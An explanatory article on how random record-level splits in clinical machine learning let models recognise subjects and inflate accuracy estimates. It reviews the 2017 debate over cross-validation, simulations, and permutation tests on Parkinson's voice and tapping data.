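# How random segment-level splits leak subject identity and inflate estimates of accuracy on new people

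## Records, people and what a test set measures

Most machine learning in medicine is supervised learning. A program receives examples with the right answers, called labels, and adjusts a model until its outputs match them. An example might be a voice recording, and its label whether the speaker has Parkinson's disease. A flexible model can memorise its examples and still fail on the next patient, so developers fit the model on some of the examples, the training set, and score it on the rest, the test set. Readers usually take the test score as a forecast of how well the model will do on new people.

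A test set can badly overestimate a model's accuracy on new people when the dataset holds many examples from each person. If developers split the examples at random, the same people appear in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by identifying the person each example came from. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) reviewed 62 studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and found that 28 had split their data this way.

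A subject is the person from whom the data come. A record is one item used to train or test a model, such as a heartbeat, a voice sample or an image slice, and a segment is a short record cut from a longer recording. A record-level split assigns records to the training and test sets at random, regardless of whose they are. Papers also call this record-wise, segment-based, sample-based, image-level or intra-patient. A subject-level split puts all of a person's records in the same set. Papers also call this subject-wise, subject-disjoint, patient-level or inter-patient. Inflation is a model's score under a record-level split minus the same model's score on the same data under a subject-level split.

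Either kind of split can be used in cross-validation, which makes fuller use of small datasets. Developers divide the data into k parts, called folds. They test the model on each fold after fitting it on the others, then average the k scores. When each fold contains exactly one person's records, this is called leave-one-subject-out cross-validation.

### What the score estimates

Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, define a learning method's generalisation error as its expected error over random draws of both the training data and the test data. Cross-validation is meant to estimate that average. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population better than it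 estimates the error of the model fitted to the data at hand. Their analysis assumes that every data point is drawn independently from one population, an assumption that repeated records of the same person usually violate.

Independence is more than the method strictly needs, however. Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, showed that the cross-validation score is unbiased whenever a held-out record stands in the same statistical relation to the training data as a future record will. Correlation between records does no harm if future records will be correlated with the training data to the same degree. The harm comes from a mismatch, and a simple model from their paper makes its size visible. Let the outcome of record l from person j be

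y_jl = x_jl·β + δ_j + ε_jl

where x holds the measured features, β their weights, δ_j an offset common to all of person j's records, and ε noise. For a person who is already in the training data, a model can estimate δ_j from the other records and add it to the prediction. For a new person the best available guess at the offset is zero.

If β is well estimated, each person has many records, and the score is squared error, then a record-level split measures the error on known people, which approaches the noise variance σ_ε². A subject-level split measures the error on new people, which is σ_δ² + σ_ε². Collecting more records from the same people does not reduce the difference of σ_δ².

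Models seldom receive the person's name as an input. They can still estimate the offset if the features reveal whose record it is.

### One recording, hundreds of records

A dataset can have thousands of records from only a few dozen people. The smartphone dataset that Saeb and colleagues used contains movement data from 30 people doing six activities. Its makers cut the signal into 2.56-second windows and computed 561 features from each, which gave 10,299 records, about 343 per person. One person's windows have a great deal in common, and laid end to end they would last less than fifteen minutes.

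Recordings from the same person resemble each other partly because they come from the same body. In *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?*, Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023) review 72 studies in which researchers tried to identify people from wearable sensor data. Identification rates were typically between 86 and 100%, from recordings of 1 to 300 seconds. In one study, researchers used two seconds of EEG, the electrical activity of the brain measured at the scalp, to identify the right person among 46 in 95% of cases. In another, they used single heartbeats to identify each of five firefighters almost without error, up to six months after the training data were recorded. Nearly all the studies had fewer than 100 participants, so the rates may not carry over to large populations, but many of the medical datasets at issue here are just as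 small.

Images carry the same kind of signature, as a much larger dataset shows. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021), a network judged whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient with an AUROC of 0.994, using a collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. (AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* (Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues, 2025) lists identification accuracies of 95 to 99% for retinal photographs and 87% for traces from continuous glucose monitors.

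People can be identified by their habits as well as their anatomy. Ten seconds of wrist movement while walking was enough to identify all 30 people in a study that Chikwetu and colleagues cite, and half a minute of typing was enough to identify people in a group of 34 with 99% accuracy.

Sensor data can also reveal which phone recorded it. *Mobile Device Identification via Sensor Fingerprinting* (2014) describes how small manufacturing flaws (a constant bias in the accelerometer, or a deviation in the gain of the microphone and speaker) can distinguish one phone from another. When each participant uses their own phone, identifying the phone also identifies the participant.

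Recordings also carry traces of the room they were made in. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, trained a classifier to identify where recordings of 128 people who stutter were made, using only the stretches without speech. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect), slightly better than the 0.85 it reached with the full audio. Finally, records from one session share that session's peculiarities, and segments cut from one continuous stretch are correlated in time, a problem that White and Power (2023) examined for EEG in *k-Fold Cross-Validation Can Significantly Over-Estimate True Classification Accuracy*.

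### How seldom a random split separates people

Take a test record from a person with R records, and let f be the fraction of all records that goes into the test set. Each of the person's other R − 1 records lands in the test set with a probability of about f, so all of them land there with a probability of about f^(R−1). In every other case the test record has at least one sibling, a record of the same person, in the training set:

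P(sibling in training) ≈ 1 − f^(R−1)

With a fifth of the data in the test set and six records per person, f^(R−1) is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, and the probability is 0.9997. About three test records in ten thousand would come from a person absent from the training set. Even with two records per person the probability is 0.8, and with three it is 0.96. (The formula errs slightly on the low side, because a test set of fixed size has a little less room after each record it takes.)

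A test record has, on average, (R − 1)(1 − f) siblings in the training set. This is four for the person with six records and about 274 for someone with 343 records, as in the smartphone data.

A random split is very unlikely to keep each person's records together by chance when a dataset has many people. In an 80/20 split, all six of a person's records fall on the same side with probability 0.8⁶ + 0.2⁶, or about 0.26. A widely used Parkinson's voice dataset has 32 people with six or seven recordings each. Assuming six each, the chance that all 32 people's recordings stay together is about 0.26³², on the order of 10⁻¹⁹. Researchers have to split by subject deliberately, since common software does not do it by default. *Cross-validation*, a chapter of the user guide to the popular Python library scikit-learn, notes that the library's function for dividing data, train_test_split, cannot take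 account of groups such as patients.

### Four people walking

Saeb and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how having records from the same person in both the training and test sets affects a model's score. Four people walk at constant speeds. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person supplies ten records, and a model must diagnose the disease from speed alone.

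A record-level split that holds out a fifth of the data puts eight of the forty records in the test set. Each person has ten records, so at least two of them remain in training, with exactly the same speed and diagnosis as that person's test records. A nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training record, scores 100%.

Under a subject-level split the model must diagnose each person from the other three. The nearest-neighbour rule then does as follows:

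| Person held out | Speed (m/s) | Nearest speed in training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1.0 | 0.6 (Parkinson's) | Parkinson's, wrong |
| Healthy | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.6 (both Parkinson's) | Parkinson's, wrong |
| Parkinson's | 0.6 | 0.4 (healthy) | Healthy, wrong |
| Parkinson's | 0.2 | 0.4 (healthy) | Healthy, wrong |

It gets all four wrong because the diagnoses alternate when the people are ordered by speed, so each person's nearest neighbour has the opposite diagnosis. Saeb and colleagues estimated subject-level accuracy at roughly 50%, reasoning that a model would fail on the slow healthy person and the fast patient. That figure fits a fixed rule such as "below 0.5 metres per second means Parkinson's", which gets the other two right. The exact number depends on the rule, and four people are too few for a reliable estimate, but both 0% and 50% are far below 100%.

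The record-level score also stays at 100% whichever two of the four walkers are given the Parkinson's diagnoses, so it doesn't depend on the disease. In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) call this effect identity confounding, in which the model uses features that identify a person instead of features that indicate the condition. They also developed a test for it based on reshuffling the diagnoses. Real data contain both kinds of feature, so accuracy usually falls less under subject-level evaluation than it does in the toy case. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) report that AUROC on the 32-person voice dataset fell from 0.892 to 0.780 when they switched to subject-level evaluation.

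A subject-level split prevents this, since training includes no records of the test person, but a model can still rely on other misleading cues. If the patients in a study happen to differ from the healthy volunteers in some lasting trait unrelated to the disease, a model can learn that trait and use it to classify the test subjects, who came from the same study. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) make this point about brain recordings in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*. Jouaiti and Ma kept speakers apart in all their experiments, and silence still predicted the diagnosis in several of their datasets.

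### Labels fixed to the person and labels that vary

How much a model gains from recognizing people depends on the label. A diagnosis is usually a between-subject label, meaning it is the same for all of a person's records. A model that can match a test record to a person in the training set can therefore give the right diagnosis even if its features are unrelated to the disease. Saeb and co-authors remark in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) that a small enough study could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of the nose.

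A within-subject label varies among one person's records, as with the activity a phone's owner is performing or the presence of a seizure. If someone has contributed equal numbers of records for six activities, a guess based only on that person's identity is right one time in six. Recognizing the person still helps indirectly, because the model can compare a new record with that person's own way of walking or climbing stairs, and one person's brisk walk may resemble another's stair climbing.

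Simulations by Hornung and colleagues are consistent with this. They generated grouped data with labels that varied within each group, then compared ordinary cross-validation with a version that kept groups whole. When the features varied freely, ordinary cross-validation understated the error only slightly with 10 groups and not noticeably with 50. When one feature was constant within each group, and so could identify the group, the understatement was considerable in many settings. Hornung and colleagues expect the largest bias when the labels are also constant within groups and each group is large, as in a diagnostic dataset with hundreds of segments per patient.

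Some labels can change from one session to the next but stay the same for most people. In a chronic stress dataset that Lin and colleagues analysed, 14 of the 17 people had the same label in every recording, so recognising the person would be enough to label most of the records correctly.

### New people or known people

The right split depends on whose data the model will be used on. A diagnostic tool is used on new people, so its test set must contain only people absent from the training data. A tool that follows one patient over time, or a blood pressure monitor that its wearer has calibrated, is used on someone whose data it already has, and withholding all of that person's records would make the test needlessly hard. In the exchange with Little and Saeb, Varoquaux states the difference formally: the expected error for new people is marginal with respect to the subject, averaged over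 everyone who might be tested, while for known people it is conditional on the subject. Hornung and colleagues recommend ordinary random splits when future records will come from groups already in the data, but they exclude measurements repeated over time from this recommendation. For those, Saeb and colleagues would train on a person's earlier records and test on later ones, because a random split lets the model use a patient's later records to predict earlier ones.

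## Smartphone activity data and the 2017 dispute over cross-validation

Much of the argument over record-level splits goes back to the paper by Saeb and colleagues. They posted it as a preprint in June 2016 under the title *Voodoo Machine Learning for Clinical Predictions*, and *GigaScience* published it in March 2017 under a less provocative title. The paper consists of an experiment on real phone data, a simulation, and the review of 62 studies. Alongside it, the journal published the exchange by Little and colleagues, in which the paper's two reviewers, Max Little and Gaël Varoquaux, gave their views and Saeb and colleagues replied.

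### Recognising activities from phone data

For the experiment, Saeb and colleagues used the smartphone dataset of 30 people and six activities. They trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 50 decision trees. They tested it with 2, 10 or 30 people and 2, 10 or 30 folds, splitting the data either by record or by subject, and repeated this 100 times with a fresh choice of people and folds.

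| People and folds | Error, subject-level split | Error, record-level split |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 2 folds | 27% | about 2% |
| 30 people, 2 folds | 9% | about 2% |
| 30 people, 30 folds | about 7% | about 2% |

With two people and two folds, the model trains on one person's movements and is tested on the other's, and it misclassifies more than a quarter of the windows. With 30 people and 30 folds, it trains on 29 people each time, and the error falls to about 7%. The record-level error hardly changes between the two cases. Record-level splitting therefore inflates accuracy by about 25 percentage points with two people and about 5 with 30. A developer who looked only at record-level scores would conclude that two volunteers were enough.

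Some of the gap may come from overlap between windows rather than from recognising people. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, notes that the windows in this dataset overlap by half, so each window shares its first 1.28 seconds with the one before and its last 1.28 seconds with the one after. In a random ten-fold split, both neighbours of a test window land in the training set with probability 0.9², or 0.81. When they do, the training set contains every measurement in the test window. Saeb and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of recognising the person.

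Random splitting can inflate scores even when windows do not overlap. Pebrianto compared random and subject-level splits on this dataset and on KU-HAR, which covers 18 activities from 89 people. He cut KU-HAR into three-second windows with no overlap. He scored a neural network by macro-F1, the F1 score averaged equally over activities. Random splitting raised the score by 0.033 on the older dataset and by 0.093 on KU-HAR. The two datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of overlap, and adjacent windows from one recording resemble each other even when they share no measurements.

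More recent work suggests that recognizing the activities of new people is harder than the 7% error implies. In *HARENA*, Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) compared 16 neural architectures and three older methods on 29 activity datasets. Performance dropped by a median of 15.0 points on people absent from training, about three times the typical spread between architectures. Most papers in the field propose a new architecture, and a careless split can easily affect the results more than the improvement a paper reports.

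### A simulated disease

Activity is a within-subject label, whereas the clinical worry is mainly about diagnoses. For those, Saeb and colleagues turned to a simulation, which has the advantage that one can generate as many new people as one likes and so learn the true error. They produced every measurement from the equation

y_srn = a·β_s + b·u_sn + c·v_srn + d·ε_n

where y_srn is the value of feature n in record r from person s. The four terms are as follows.

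- β_s is the disease, +1 for a patient and −1 for a healthy person. Its strength a is 0.5.
- u_sn is the person's signature. The program draws it once for each person and feature, from a normal distribution with variance 1, so it is the same in all of that person's records. Its strength is b.
- v_srn is the variation from one record to the next. The program draws it afresh, from the same distribution, for every record. Its strength is c.
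- ε_n is one draw per feature, common to the whole population, with strength d = 0.1. It shifts everyone's records equally and has no bearing on who is ill.

Each simulated person had 100 records of ten features. Saeb and colleagues varied b and c from 0 to 2, and the number of people from 4 to 32, half of them patients. They put half the data in the test set and trained a random forest to tell patients' records from healthy people's. They then measured the true error by testing each model on ten new simulated people.

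When b and c were both small, the disease dominated the features and both kinds of split gave a low error. Raising c made the task harder, especially under a subject-level split. Raising b strengthened each person's signature. With four people, this left the record-level error unchanged but greatly raised the subject-level error. With 32 people, the record-level error rose too, but it stayed lower than the subject-level error. The gap was widest in small studies. The subject-level error stayed close to the true error as the number of people changed, while the record-level error was far below it.

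A short calculation from the equation explains why b matters so much. Nobody knows a new person's signature in advance, so it acts as extra noise, and each feature scatters around its healthy or diseased average with variance b² + c². The best possible rule removes the common shift, adds up the N features and reads the diagnosis off the sign of the sum. Its error on a single record is

Φ(−a√N / √(b² + c²))

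where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take b = 2 and c = 0.5. With a = 0.5 and N = 10 the error is about 22%, and no model can do better on one record from a stranger. If the person is already in the training set, the picture is very different. Two people's signatures typically lie about b√(2N), or 9 units, apart in the ten-dimensional space of features, while each person's records scatter by only 0.5 along each axis. A model can match nearly every record to its owner and copy the diagnosis, with an error close to zero.

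Saeb and colleagues give the same explanation for the narrower gap in larger simulated studies, where having more people makes it harder to tell them apart. Their simulation favors subject-level splits because it generates the ten new people from the same equation as everyone else. In a real study, participants are guaranteed to represent future patients only if they are a random sample of those patients.

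### The review of 62 studies

To find out how common the practice was, Saeb and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers published after 2010 with "wearable", "smartphone" or "accelerometer" in the title and terms for disease and cross-validation in the text. They screened the first 200 of 369 results, read 87 papers in full and kept 62. They counted a study as record-level if it had more folds than people, if its authors described a random split of the whole dataset, or if the same person's identifier appeared in both training and test data. They excluded studies with too little detail to tell.

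Of the 62 studies, 28 (45%) were record-level. Saeb and colleagues could extract an accuracy from 47 of the 62. The median error was 5.6% in the record-level studies and 13.0% in the subject-level studies, a statistically significant difference (rank test, p < 0.01). The record-level studies had a median of 9.0 citations, compared with 10.5 for the others, so readers do not seem to have discounted them.

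The difference between 5.6% and 13.0% does not measure inflation, unlike the gap in the activity experiment, because the two groups of studies dealt with different diseases, sensors and patients, and the record-level group may have had easier tasks. The review is better evidence of how common record-level splitting was, at least among the wearable-sensor papers that Google Scholar ranked highest.

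### Little's objection

Little, a mathematician at Aston University, agreed that Saeb and colleagues had found an important problem and that complex models can exploit a person's identity, but he denied that splitting by subject would fix it.

Little's argument starts from the usual assumption behind cross-validation, that the records are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same source and none influences another. He asked readers to imagine generating each record by picking a person at random and then drawing a value from that person's own distribution, a process statisticians call a mixture model. The values form clusters, one per person, and a flexible model can use the clusters to identify people. The data are still independent and identically distributed, because every record comes from the same two steps, carried out without regard to the other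 records.

It follows that a random split is valid, because the training and test sets are samples from the same mixture, which is all the theory requires. A subject-level split divides the records by subject, the variable that produces the clusters. The test set then comes from one cluster and the training set from the others, so their distributions differ. Little concluded that the subject-level score is then not a consistent estimate of the error, meaning that it need not converge to the true value as the data grow.

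Little supported this with voice recordings from an earlier Parkinson's study he had co-written. For one feature, he compared each person's values with everyone else's, and the two distributions differed significantly for every person. Successive recordings from the same person were almost uncorrelated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.06. The records therefore looked clustered but independent, as in his model. He argued that even if there were a hidden dependence, one strong enough to cluster the data by person would also make the training and test distributions differ, so a subject-level split would still break the assumption.

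In his view, the practical consequence is underfitting. If one participant shows the disease in a way that nobody else in the study does, holding that person out removes part of the pattern from the training set, and no model can be expected to predict the missing part. The gap that Saeb and colleagues found might therefore arise because subject-level scores are too pessimistic. Their evidence consisted of prediction errors, which are consistent with both his explanation and theirs, and he regarded their simulation as a toy model built to display the flaw.

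Little argued that the problem is the confound itself, which researchers should find and remove. Changing the split leaves it in the data, along with any others. For example, if all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model could appear to diagnose the disease by estimating age, and a subject-level split would not reveal the problem. Readers might even trust the result because the study had followed the approved procedure. Little also warned that leave-one-subject-out scores vary widely when a study has few participants and they differ greatly from one another. He suggested trying both splits and treating an unexpected gap between their scores as a sign of a confound.

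### Averaging over people

Varoquaux, of the French research institute INRIA, approached the dispute by writing down what cross-validation is supposed to measure. He represents the outcome as y = f(X, Z) + e, where X holds the features, e is noise and Z is a confound, here the identity of each record's owner. Cross-validation estimates

E_train[ E_(y,X)[ error(y, f̂_train(X)) ] ]

where f̂_train is the model fitted to a particular training set. This is the generalisation error defined earlier, with the average over new data on the inside and the average over training sets on the outside.

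This formula does not include Z, the subject's identity, and when identity matters, one has to decide how to treat it. Varoquaux takes the expectation marginally with respect to Z when predicting for new patients, which calls for a subject-level split. When a prognosis uses a patient's own past, he takes the expectation conditionally on Z, and each person should have records in both the training and test sets.

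The distinction between conditional and marginal accuracy resolves the apparent paradox in Little's argument. The records in his mixture model are identically distributed as long as the next record comes from the same list of people. A random split then correctly estimates conditional accuracy, which is accuracy on those people. A hospital that wants to diagnose new patients needs to know marginal accuracy, because its next record will come from someone who isn't on the list.

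In *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019) later proved the condition under which cross-validation is unbiased for squared error. Yuval and Rosset extended this condition to other measures of error. Rabinowicz and Rosset cite the 2017 exchange as an earlier, informal statement of the idea. They also share one of Little's complaints, that researchers often avoid ordinary cross-validation because they wrongly believe that correlated data always invalidate it.

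Their paper also includes a formula for the bias when the condition fails. It applies to models such as linear regression, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training outcomes. If future records are uncorrelated with the training data, the cross-validated error is too low, on average, by

(2/n) Σ_k Σ_j h_kj · Cov(y_k, y_j)

where n is the number of records and h_kj is the weight of training record j in the prediction for held-out record k. Apply this to the earlier model, in which each person has an offset δ with variance σ_δ². Two records have covariance σ_δ² if they come from the same person and zero otherwise. The bias is then 2σ_δ² multiplied by the average total weight that predictions place on the held-out record's siblings. (If siblings carry all the weight, this is twice the σ_δ² in the earlier example. There the model guessed zero for a stranger's offset, whereas here it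 carries over the offset of somebody in the training data.)

Little had blamed an interaction between clustered data and certain complex algorithms, but the formula shows that the problem is wider. Rabinowicz and Rosset point out that the bias occurs even with a regression method that does not estimate personal offsets, because the offsets of the people in the training set still affect its coefficients.

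*Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017) tests Little's model with a simulation of 20 people, 13 labeled as patients and 7 as controls, each with 10 to 20 records of ten features. Each person's records varied independently around a personal average, as in the mixture model, and the diagnosis had no effect on the features, so the true AUROC for new people is 0.5. A random forest still reached 0.89 under a record-level split. The data meet Little's conditions for a valid record-level split, but the resulting score does not predict how well the classifier would perform in a clinic.

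Little's remaining objection was that a held-out person has a different distribution from everyone else. Saeb and colleagues replied that if a study recruits people at random from the population it is meant to serve, a held-out person is for practical purposes no different from anyone outside the study. This seems right. Little's comparison of the voice recordings showed that each participant differs from the others, but the next patient will differ from them too, and a score for new patients ought to include that difference. Any one held-out person may be unusual, but the average over many reflects how unusual patients typically are.

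The reply depends on the sampling, however, because volunteers for a phone study may not resemble the patients in a clinic. Rabinowicz and Rosset add that leaving out one cluster at a time can give a biased estimate when the clusters differ greatly in size, and may not be valid when some clusters are distributed differently from the rest. Both problems are plausible in a small medical dataset.

The authors in turn agreed with Little that a subject-level split is not conservative enough when developers repeatedly adjust a model while watching its subject-level score. Doing so uses information from the test subjects, even though no individual model trains on them. The authors recommended test data that stay isolated from the beginning, or a preregistered replication. They still objected to record-level splits for diagnosis, and asked for a chance to "short the stocks of the resulting start-ups"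 if others kept using them.

### What error to expect, and why it is high

The dispute mixed up the question of what error to expect on a new person with the question of why that error is high. Little's objections do not overturn the subject-level estimate of the error, but several of them help explain why it is high.

If a study has too few participants for a model to learn all the forms that a disease can take, the model will underfit and do badly on new patients. A poor subject-level score accurately predicts that performance. Developers who know that underfitting is the cause can recruit more people, but underfitting is not a reason to report the record-level score in the meantime.

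Subject-level cross-validation can slightly underestimate the final model's accuracy, because developers usually train that model on everyone but train each cross-validation model on fewer people. In the activity data, increasing the number of training subjects from 15 to 29 reduced the error from 9% to about 7%. Adding the thirtieth person would be unlikely to reduce it to the 2% estimated with the record-level split.

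Chaibub Neto and colleagues found some underfitting in phone data from people with Parkinson's disease, and it shrank as they added participants. Their permutation test on the same data did not support the idea that underfitting alone could explain the difference in results between the splits.

Little's warning about other confounds still holds. He gave the hypothetical example of healthy participants who are younger than the patients, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues found this imbalance in mPower, the smartphone study that supplied their data. They had to match patients and controls by age before they could interpret their results.

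Varoquaux agreed that a different split can measure the effect of a confound without removing it, and he described two cases from his own work. In the first, he and his colleagues predicted people's ages from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, and movement alters the images, so the model might have been detecting movement. They checked by testing it on a subset of people in whom age and movement were uncorrelated. He thought training on such a subset would have been a poor remedy, because it would have discarded data and produced a model whose predictions movement could easily distort. In the second, they wanted to know whether diagnosis from brain images would work at other hospitals, so they held out entire sites.

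The suggestion to run both splits is also sound. The gap between the two scores shows how much a model gains from training on data from the same people it is tested on. Hornung and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which the ranking of learning methods also changed depending on whether the researchers evaluated them on known or new clusters. Someone who picks a method by its record-level score may therefore pick the wrong one for new patients.

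Even when a model is meant for people it already knows, a random split may answer the wrong question. Yuval and Rosset consider outcomes that contain one offset for the person, with variance σ_u², and another for the day, with variance σ_s². If a model has estimated the offsets of its training data well and guesses zero for the rest, its expected squared errors are:

| Future record | Expected squared error |
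|---|---|
| Known person, known day | σ_ε² |
| Known person, new day | σ_s² + σ_ε² |
| New person, new day | σ_u² + σ_s² + σ_ε² |

A random split measures the error in the top row, but the owner of a wearable device will normally use it on days that are not in the training data. In Varoquaux's terms, the expectation should be conditional on the person and marginal over days. *Take it Personally* (2026), a study of emotion detection from optical pulse recordings, tested the model on known people this way by dividing each participant's data chronologically by whole days. It tested the model on new people by holding out one participant at a time.

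Varoquaux also warned about imprecise error estimates, a problem that affects subject-level splits too. Leave-one-out cross-validation measures error poorly because each test set contains a single sample, and he did not accept that having many folds makes up for this. Leaving out one subject in a diagnostic study has nearly the same problem, however many records that person supplied, because all the records have the same label. An AUROC cannot be calculated within such a fold because it requires both patients and controls. He also objected to computing statistics on predictions pooled from all the folds, since each test subject also helps train the models for the other folds. He recommended repeated random splits with larger test sets, typically 10 to 20% of the data.

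He returned to the subject in *Cross-validation failure* (2017), discussing brain-imaging experiments in which cross-validation estimates of accuracy were typically off by around 10 percentage points in either direction. He attributed these errors to small samples and considered diagnostic comparisons between subjects among the worst affected.

Repeating the random splits does not add participants, and it can make comparisons between models misleading. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), including Konrad Kording from the original Saeb paper, simulated such comparisons in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*. They found that statistical tests which treat the folds as independent detect false differences more often as the number of repetitions increases, with the rate rising towards 100%.

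## Parkinson's disease from voice recordings

Parkinson's disease often affects the voice, making it breathy, quiet or unsteady in pitch. In *Suitability of dysphonia measurements for telemonitoring of Parkinson's disease*, Little, McSharry and colleagues cite research estimating that about 90% of patients have some vocal impairment. Patients could take a voice test at home, so researchers have put a lot of work into diagnosing the disease from short recordings. Much of that work uses two small public datasets.

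The smaller dataset comes from that same study, whose first author, Max Little, later objected to subject-level splits. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts it as the *Oxford Parkinson's Disease Detection Dataset* (2008). It contains 195 recordings of people holding a vowel for between 1 and 36 seconds. The repository lists 31 people, 23 of them with Parkinson's, but later analysts count 32 and 24 in the file itself. The original study reported 91.4% correct classification, compared with about 75% for labelling everyone a patient. That figure was the best result from a search through every combination of ten acoustic measures, which tends to favour combinations that do well by chance, however the data are split.

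The larger dataset, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Parkinsons Telemonitoring* (2009), has 5,875 recordings from 42 people with early Parkinson's, about 140 per person. They recorded themselves at home during a six-month trial. Because everyone in the dataset has Parkinson's, the task is to predict the severity of the disease on a clinical scale.

Datasets like these give a model far more material for learning to recognise people than for learning to recognise a disease. The smaller one has only eight healthy people to show how healthy voices vary. If the model has trained on recordings of all eight, it can remember which voices are healthy instead of learning that variation. Datta and Miranda Soberanis note that later studies of both datasets have repeatedly used random record-level splits.

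### Shuffling diagnoses between people

Chaibub Neto and colleagues devised a permutation test to determine what a record-level model has learned, which the gap between record-level and subject-level scores alone cannot show. They had used the underlying idea in *On the analysis of personalized medication response* (2017) to show that a participant's phone data act as a "digital fingerprint". The test has five steps.

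1. Split the records at random into a training half and a test half, ignoring whose they are. Train a model on the true diagnoses and note its AUROC.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses between people. Each person keeps a single label for all of their records, but it may now be the wrong one.
3. Keep the same split, and train a new model on the shuffled labels.
4. Score that model on the test half, against the shuffled labels.
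5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (1,000 in the published analysis) and collect the scores. Statisticians call this collection a null distribution.

The shuffled labels have no systematic connection with the disease, so a model cannot score well by detecting it, but training and test records from the same person still have the same label. If the null distribution is centred well above 0.5, the model is recognising people. The share of shuffles on which the model scores at least as well as it does with the true diagnoses gives a p-value for whether it has also learned anything about the disease.

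A case with eight people is small enough to work out exactly. Four are patients and four are controls, and each has one record in the training set and one in the test set. There are 70 ways to choose which four people get the patient label.

Suppose the features identify every person perfectly but are unrelated to the disease. The model matches each test record to a training record from the same person and copies the label, so it scores 1.00 under all 70 labellings. Now suppose instead that the only feature has the same high value in every patient and the same low value in every control. If two patients swap labels with two controls, half of the people in each group are labelled as patients, so the feature doesn't help predict the label and the AUROC is 0.50, counting ties as half. If only one patient and one control swap labels, the feature still predicts the label for six of the eight people,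 and the AUROC is 0.75.

| Patients who trade labels with controls | Number of labellings | AUROC if features show only identity | AUROC if the feature shows only disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true diagnoses) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 36 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 (exact reverse) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both models score 1.00 with the true diagnoses, but shuffling the diagnoses distinguishes them. In the identity case, every labelling scores as well as the true one, so p = 1. In the disease case, only two of the 70 labellings do, so p is about 0.03.

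The average in the last column is 0.63 rather than 0.50 because shuffling the few labels in a small group often leaves them partly aligned with the real ones. A disease marker also distinguishes people, though only into two groups. In a preprint, Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated 20 people whose records differed only through the disease, and the null distribution had a median of 0.55. A null distribution centred slightly above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on traits specific to each person.

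They also designed a second test, of whether the centre is further above 0.5 than chance would allow. It shuffles the features among all the records, which removes any trace of identity, and then repeats the whole procedure. With 1,000 feature shuffles and 300 label shuffles for each, this means training 300,000 models. For AUROC there is a shortcut. If a model is only guessing and no predictions tie, its AUROC has a standard deviation of about

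√((n + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀))

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patient and control records in the test set and n is their sum. The shortcut compares the median of the null distribution with this spread. It is conservative, because medians vary less than single scores, so it can miss mild identity confounding but seldom raises a false alarm.

### Voice and finger tapping

Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to a voice task and a finger-tapping task from mPower. They began with 11 men with Parkinson's and 11 without, matched by age and then education. Each man had supplied at least 100 records over six months. For each task they trained a random forest, using 13 features for voice and 41 for tapping.

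The voice model reached an AUROC of 0.952 under a record-level split, but the median was 0.954 when the diagnoses were shuffled. The model predicted the true diagnoses no better than shuffled ones (p = 0.58), and the same held in each of 30 different record-level splits. If the test half contained 550 records from each group, the shortcut formula gives a standard deviation of 0.017, which puts the shuffled median about 26 standard deviations above chance.

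For tapping, the null distribution was again far above 0.5, but the true diagnoses scored better than nearly all of the shuffled ones (p = 0.014). The tapping model was therefore using some signal of the disease as well as subject identity. Under a subject-level split, some of the disease signal remained, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.055). The voice model again showed no evidence of disease signal (p = 0.72).

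Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast. A voice depends on its owner's anatomy, which a tapping game captures less well. Phone recordings are also affected by background noise and the microphone's distance from the speaker's mouth, which can be consistent for one person at home but differ between people. The second reason would apply less to the Oxford recordings, which Little and his co-authors made in a sound-treated booth with the microphone fixed 8 centimetres from the lips. The null distributions for that dataset were still far above 0.5, as they were for a third public voice dataset with 40 people and 26 recordings each.

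The team then repeated the mPower analysis with more people, using 42 and then 240 participants for voice and about 50 and then 290 for tapping. The null distributions moved down as the groups grew, but they remained high for voice. A model has more trouble telling 240 people apart than 22. The larger groups also had fewer records per person (at least 50 and then at least 10, down from 100), which leaves less data for learning each voice. The comparison cannot separate these two causes.

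### Underfitting, and the limits of the test

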